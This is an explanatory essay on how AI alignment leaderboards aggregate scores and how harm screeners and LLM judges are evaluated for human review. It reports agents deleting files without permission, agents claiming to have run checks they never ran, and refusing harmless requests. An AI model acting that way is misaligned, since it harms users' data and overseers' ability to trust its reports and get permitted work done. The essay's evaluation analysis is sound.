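The public *Alignment Leaderboard* for this benchmark lists each model's pass rate and its "weak spot", the group of behaviours with the most failures. If this means the number of failures, large categories will be listed too often. For example, a model that fails 20 per cent of the robustness scenarios (15 failures) and 10 per cent of the non-manipulation scenarios (24 failures) would have non-manipulation listed as its weak spot. Comparing failure rates by category would avoid the problem.

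### When one dimension decides the order

The EuroSafeAI Alignment Index gives every model a score from 0 to 100 on each of four dimensions, based partly on the EU AI Act, and averages them. This makes it possible to recompute the order. These are five of the models in an early version, from EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*:

| Model | Four scores | Average (rank) | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's leading Qwen model | 68.6, 100, 93.9, 83 | 86 (2) | 68.6 |
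| GPT-5.2 | 79.2, 100, 79.1, 79 | 84 (3) | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.3, 97, 95.1, 56.7 | 79 (4) | 56.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.6, 89, 92.2, 63 | 78 (5) | 63.0 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 76.4, 100, 1.9, 78 | 64 (7) | 1.9 |

If models were ranked by their worst score, GPT-5.2 would overtake the Qwen model by ten points, and Llama 4 Maverick would overtake DeepSeek V3.2. In a later version with newer models, listed in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, GPT-5.4 would overtake GPT-5.5, but only by 60 to 59.

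GPT-5-Codex shows a weakness in both ranking by average and ranking by worst dimension. Its average earns it a grade of "fair", although it scores almost nothing on one dimension. But seven other models in that version also score below 3 on that dimension, while the leading models score above 79. This gap may come from a fault in the test, such as an answer format that some models don't follow. A faulty test would affect only a quarter of the average score, but it would entirely determine a model's worst-dimension ranking. A company that sees a score near zero should read some of the answers before rejecting the model.

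### Failures in real use

The Arena Alignment Index, which Arena introduced on 8 October 2026, compares 27 models over 90,000 sessions in which real users gave work to agents. Arena names GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models and says that alignment has improved from one generation to the next. It also reports serious failures by leading models, such as deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks they never ran.

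How such an index combines failures matters a great deal because these two failures have very different consequences. For its general agent leaderboard, Arena published a method that scored five signals separately, including whether users confirmed success and whether the agent tried to use tools that don't exist, and then averaged them. If the Alignment Index works similarly, a model that often deletes files can offset the effect on its score by reporting its work honestly.

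A worst-category version would be hard to estimate from these data. The 90,000 sessions include only about 3,300 per model. If one model deletes files without permission in one session per 1,000 and another does so in two per 1,000, the expected counts are about three and seven, and chance will often reverse their order. The average is more stable because it includes common and mostly minor failures. A company would learn more about rare, serious failures from a targeted test with many risky situations than from a re-weighted index.

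Some indexes average safety with usefulness. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces one that measures how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. Unlike the safety part of RewardBench 2, this index would not reward a model for refusing everything. But suppose one model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests and answers 80 per cent of harmless ones, while another manages 90 per cent on both. A plain average puts the second ahead, by 90 to 89.5, although it lets through ten times as many harmful requests. A company should therefore ask for the two rates separately.

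### Choosing which outputs to read

After deployment, people can usually read only a small part of what a system produces. A screener, which can be a small classifier or an LLM judge, ranks the outputs by how likely they are to be harmful, and reviewers start at the top. Researchers often score screeners by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful output ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, so it is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

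Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs a day, of which 50 are harmful, and reviewers can read 100. Screener P ranks 40 of the harmful outputs in its top 100 and scatters the other ten at random through the rest. Screener Q ranks ten of them in its top 100 and scatters the other 40 at random through places 101 to 1,000.

P's AUC is the average share of the 9,950 harmless outputs ranked below its two groups of harmful outputs, weighted by group size. If the top 100 outputs are in random order, each harmful output there ranks above 99.7 per cent of the harmless outputs on average, and each of the scattered ones ranks above 49.7 per cent. The AUC is therefore 0.8 × 0.997 + 0.2 × 0.497 = 0.90. For Q, the two figures are 99.5 and 94.8 per cent, and the AUC is 0.2 × 0.995 + 0.8 × 0.948 = 0.96.

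Q has the higher AUC, but reviewers who use P catch four times as many harmful outputs. Precision within the budget, the share of the outputs they read that are harmful, is 40 per cent with P and 10 per cent with Q. Which screener is better depends on how much the reviewers can read:

| Outputs read | Harmful ones found with P | Harmful ones found with Q |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 10 |
| 500 | 40 | 28 |
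| 790 | 41 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 41 | 50 |

AUC gives equal weight to every place in the list, including the 9,000 places below the first thousand that nobody would read. Most of P's loss in AUC comes from ten harmful outputs ranked there, which the reviewers would miss with either screener. Q is the better first filter if a slower, more accurate model can read its top 1,000 outputs and pass 100 on to people.

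AUC also does not account for how rare harmful outputs are. Suppose a classifier flags 90 per cent of harmful outputs and 1 per cent of harmless ones. On a benchmark in which half the items are harmful, 99 per cent of its flags are correct. On the 10,000 outputs above, it flags 45 harmful and about 100 harmless ones, so only 31 per cent of its flags are correct. That is also more flags than the reviewers can read.

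The example shows that the two scores can disagree, but not how often they do for real harm classifiers. Petrova and Burden found a related result when they compared their judge with human raters on 50 conversations. The judge's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.84 with the raters' scores. But when the judge and the raters marked which listed faults each conversation contained, the F1 score for their agreement was only 0.11. F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's marks that people confirmed) with recall (the share of people's marks that the judge found).

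F1 always lies between precision and recall, so at least one of them was no higher than 11 per cent. The judge was good at telling which conversations went badly but poor at naming the fault. Its overall scores might work well for choosing conversations to review, but a team searching for one particular fault might miss most cases or read many false alarms. The evidence is thin, since only eight of the 50 conversations were clear failures. The *Alignment Leaderboard* also gives a different F1, 0.33, and attributes the low figure to how rarely the faults occurred.

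Differences in strictness between judges also matter when a team reviews every conversation below a fixed score. On the same set of about 450 conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 gave an average score of 4.06 and GPT-5.2 an average of 3.43, although their scores had a correlation of 0.77. With a cutoff of 4, the team would have far more to read if GPT-5.2 were the judge. If the team instead reads the 100 lowest-scoring conversations, its workload is the same with either judge, and only the order of the scores affects which conversations it reads.

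A developer can compare two screeners by having people read the top 100 outputs from each, at most 200 in total, and count the harmful ones. This would have shown P's advantage over Q within two days of normal reviewing. Measuring what a screener misses takes much longer. P leaves ten harmful outputs among the 9,900 that nobody reads, so a random sample of 1,000 of those outputs would contain about one harmful output.
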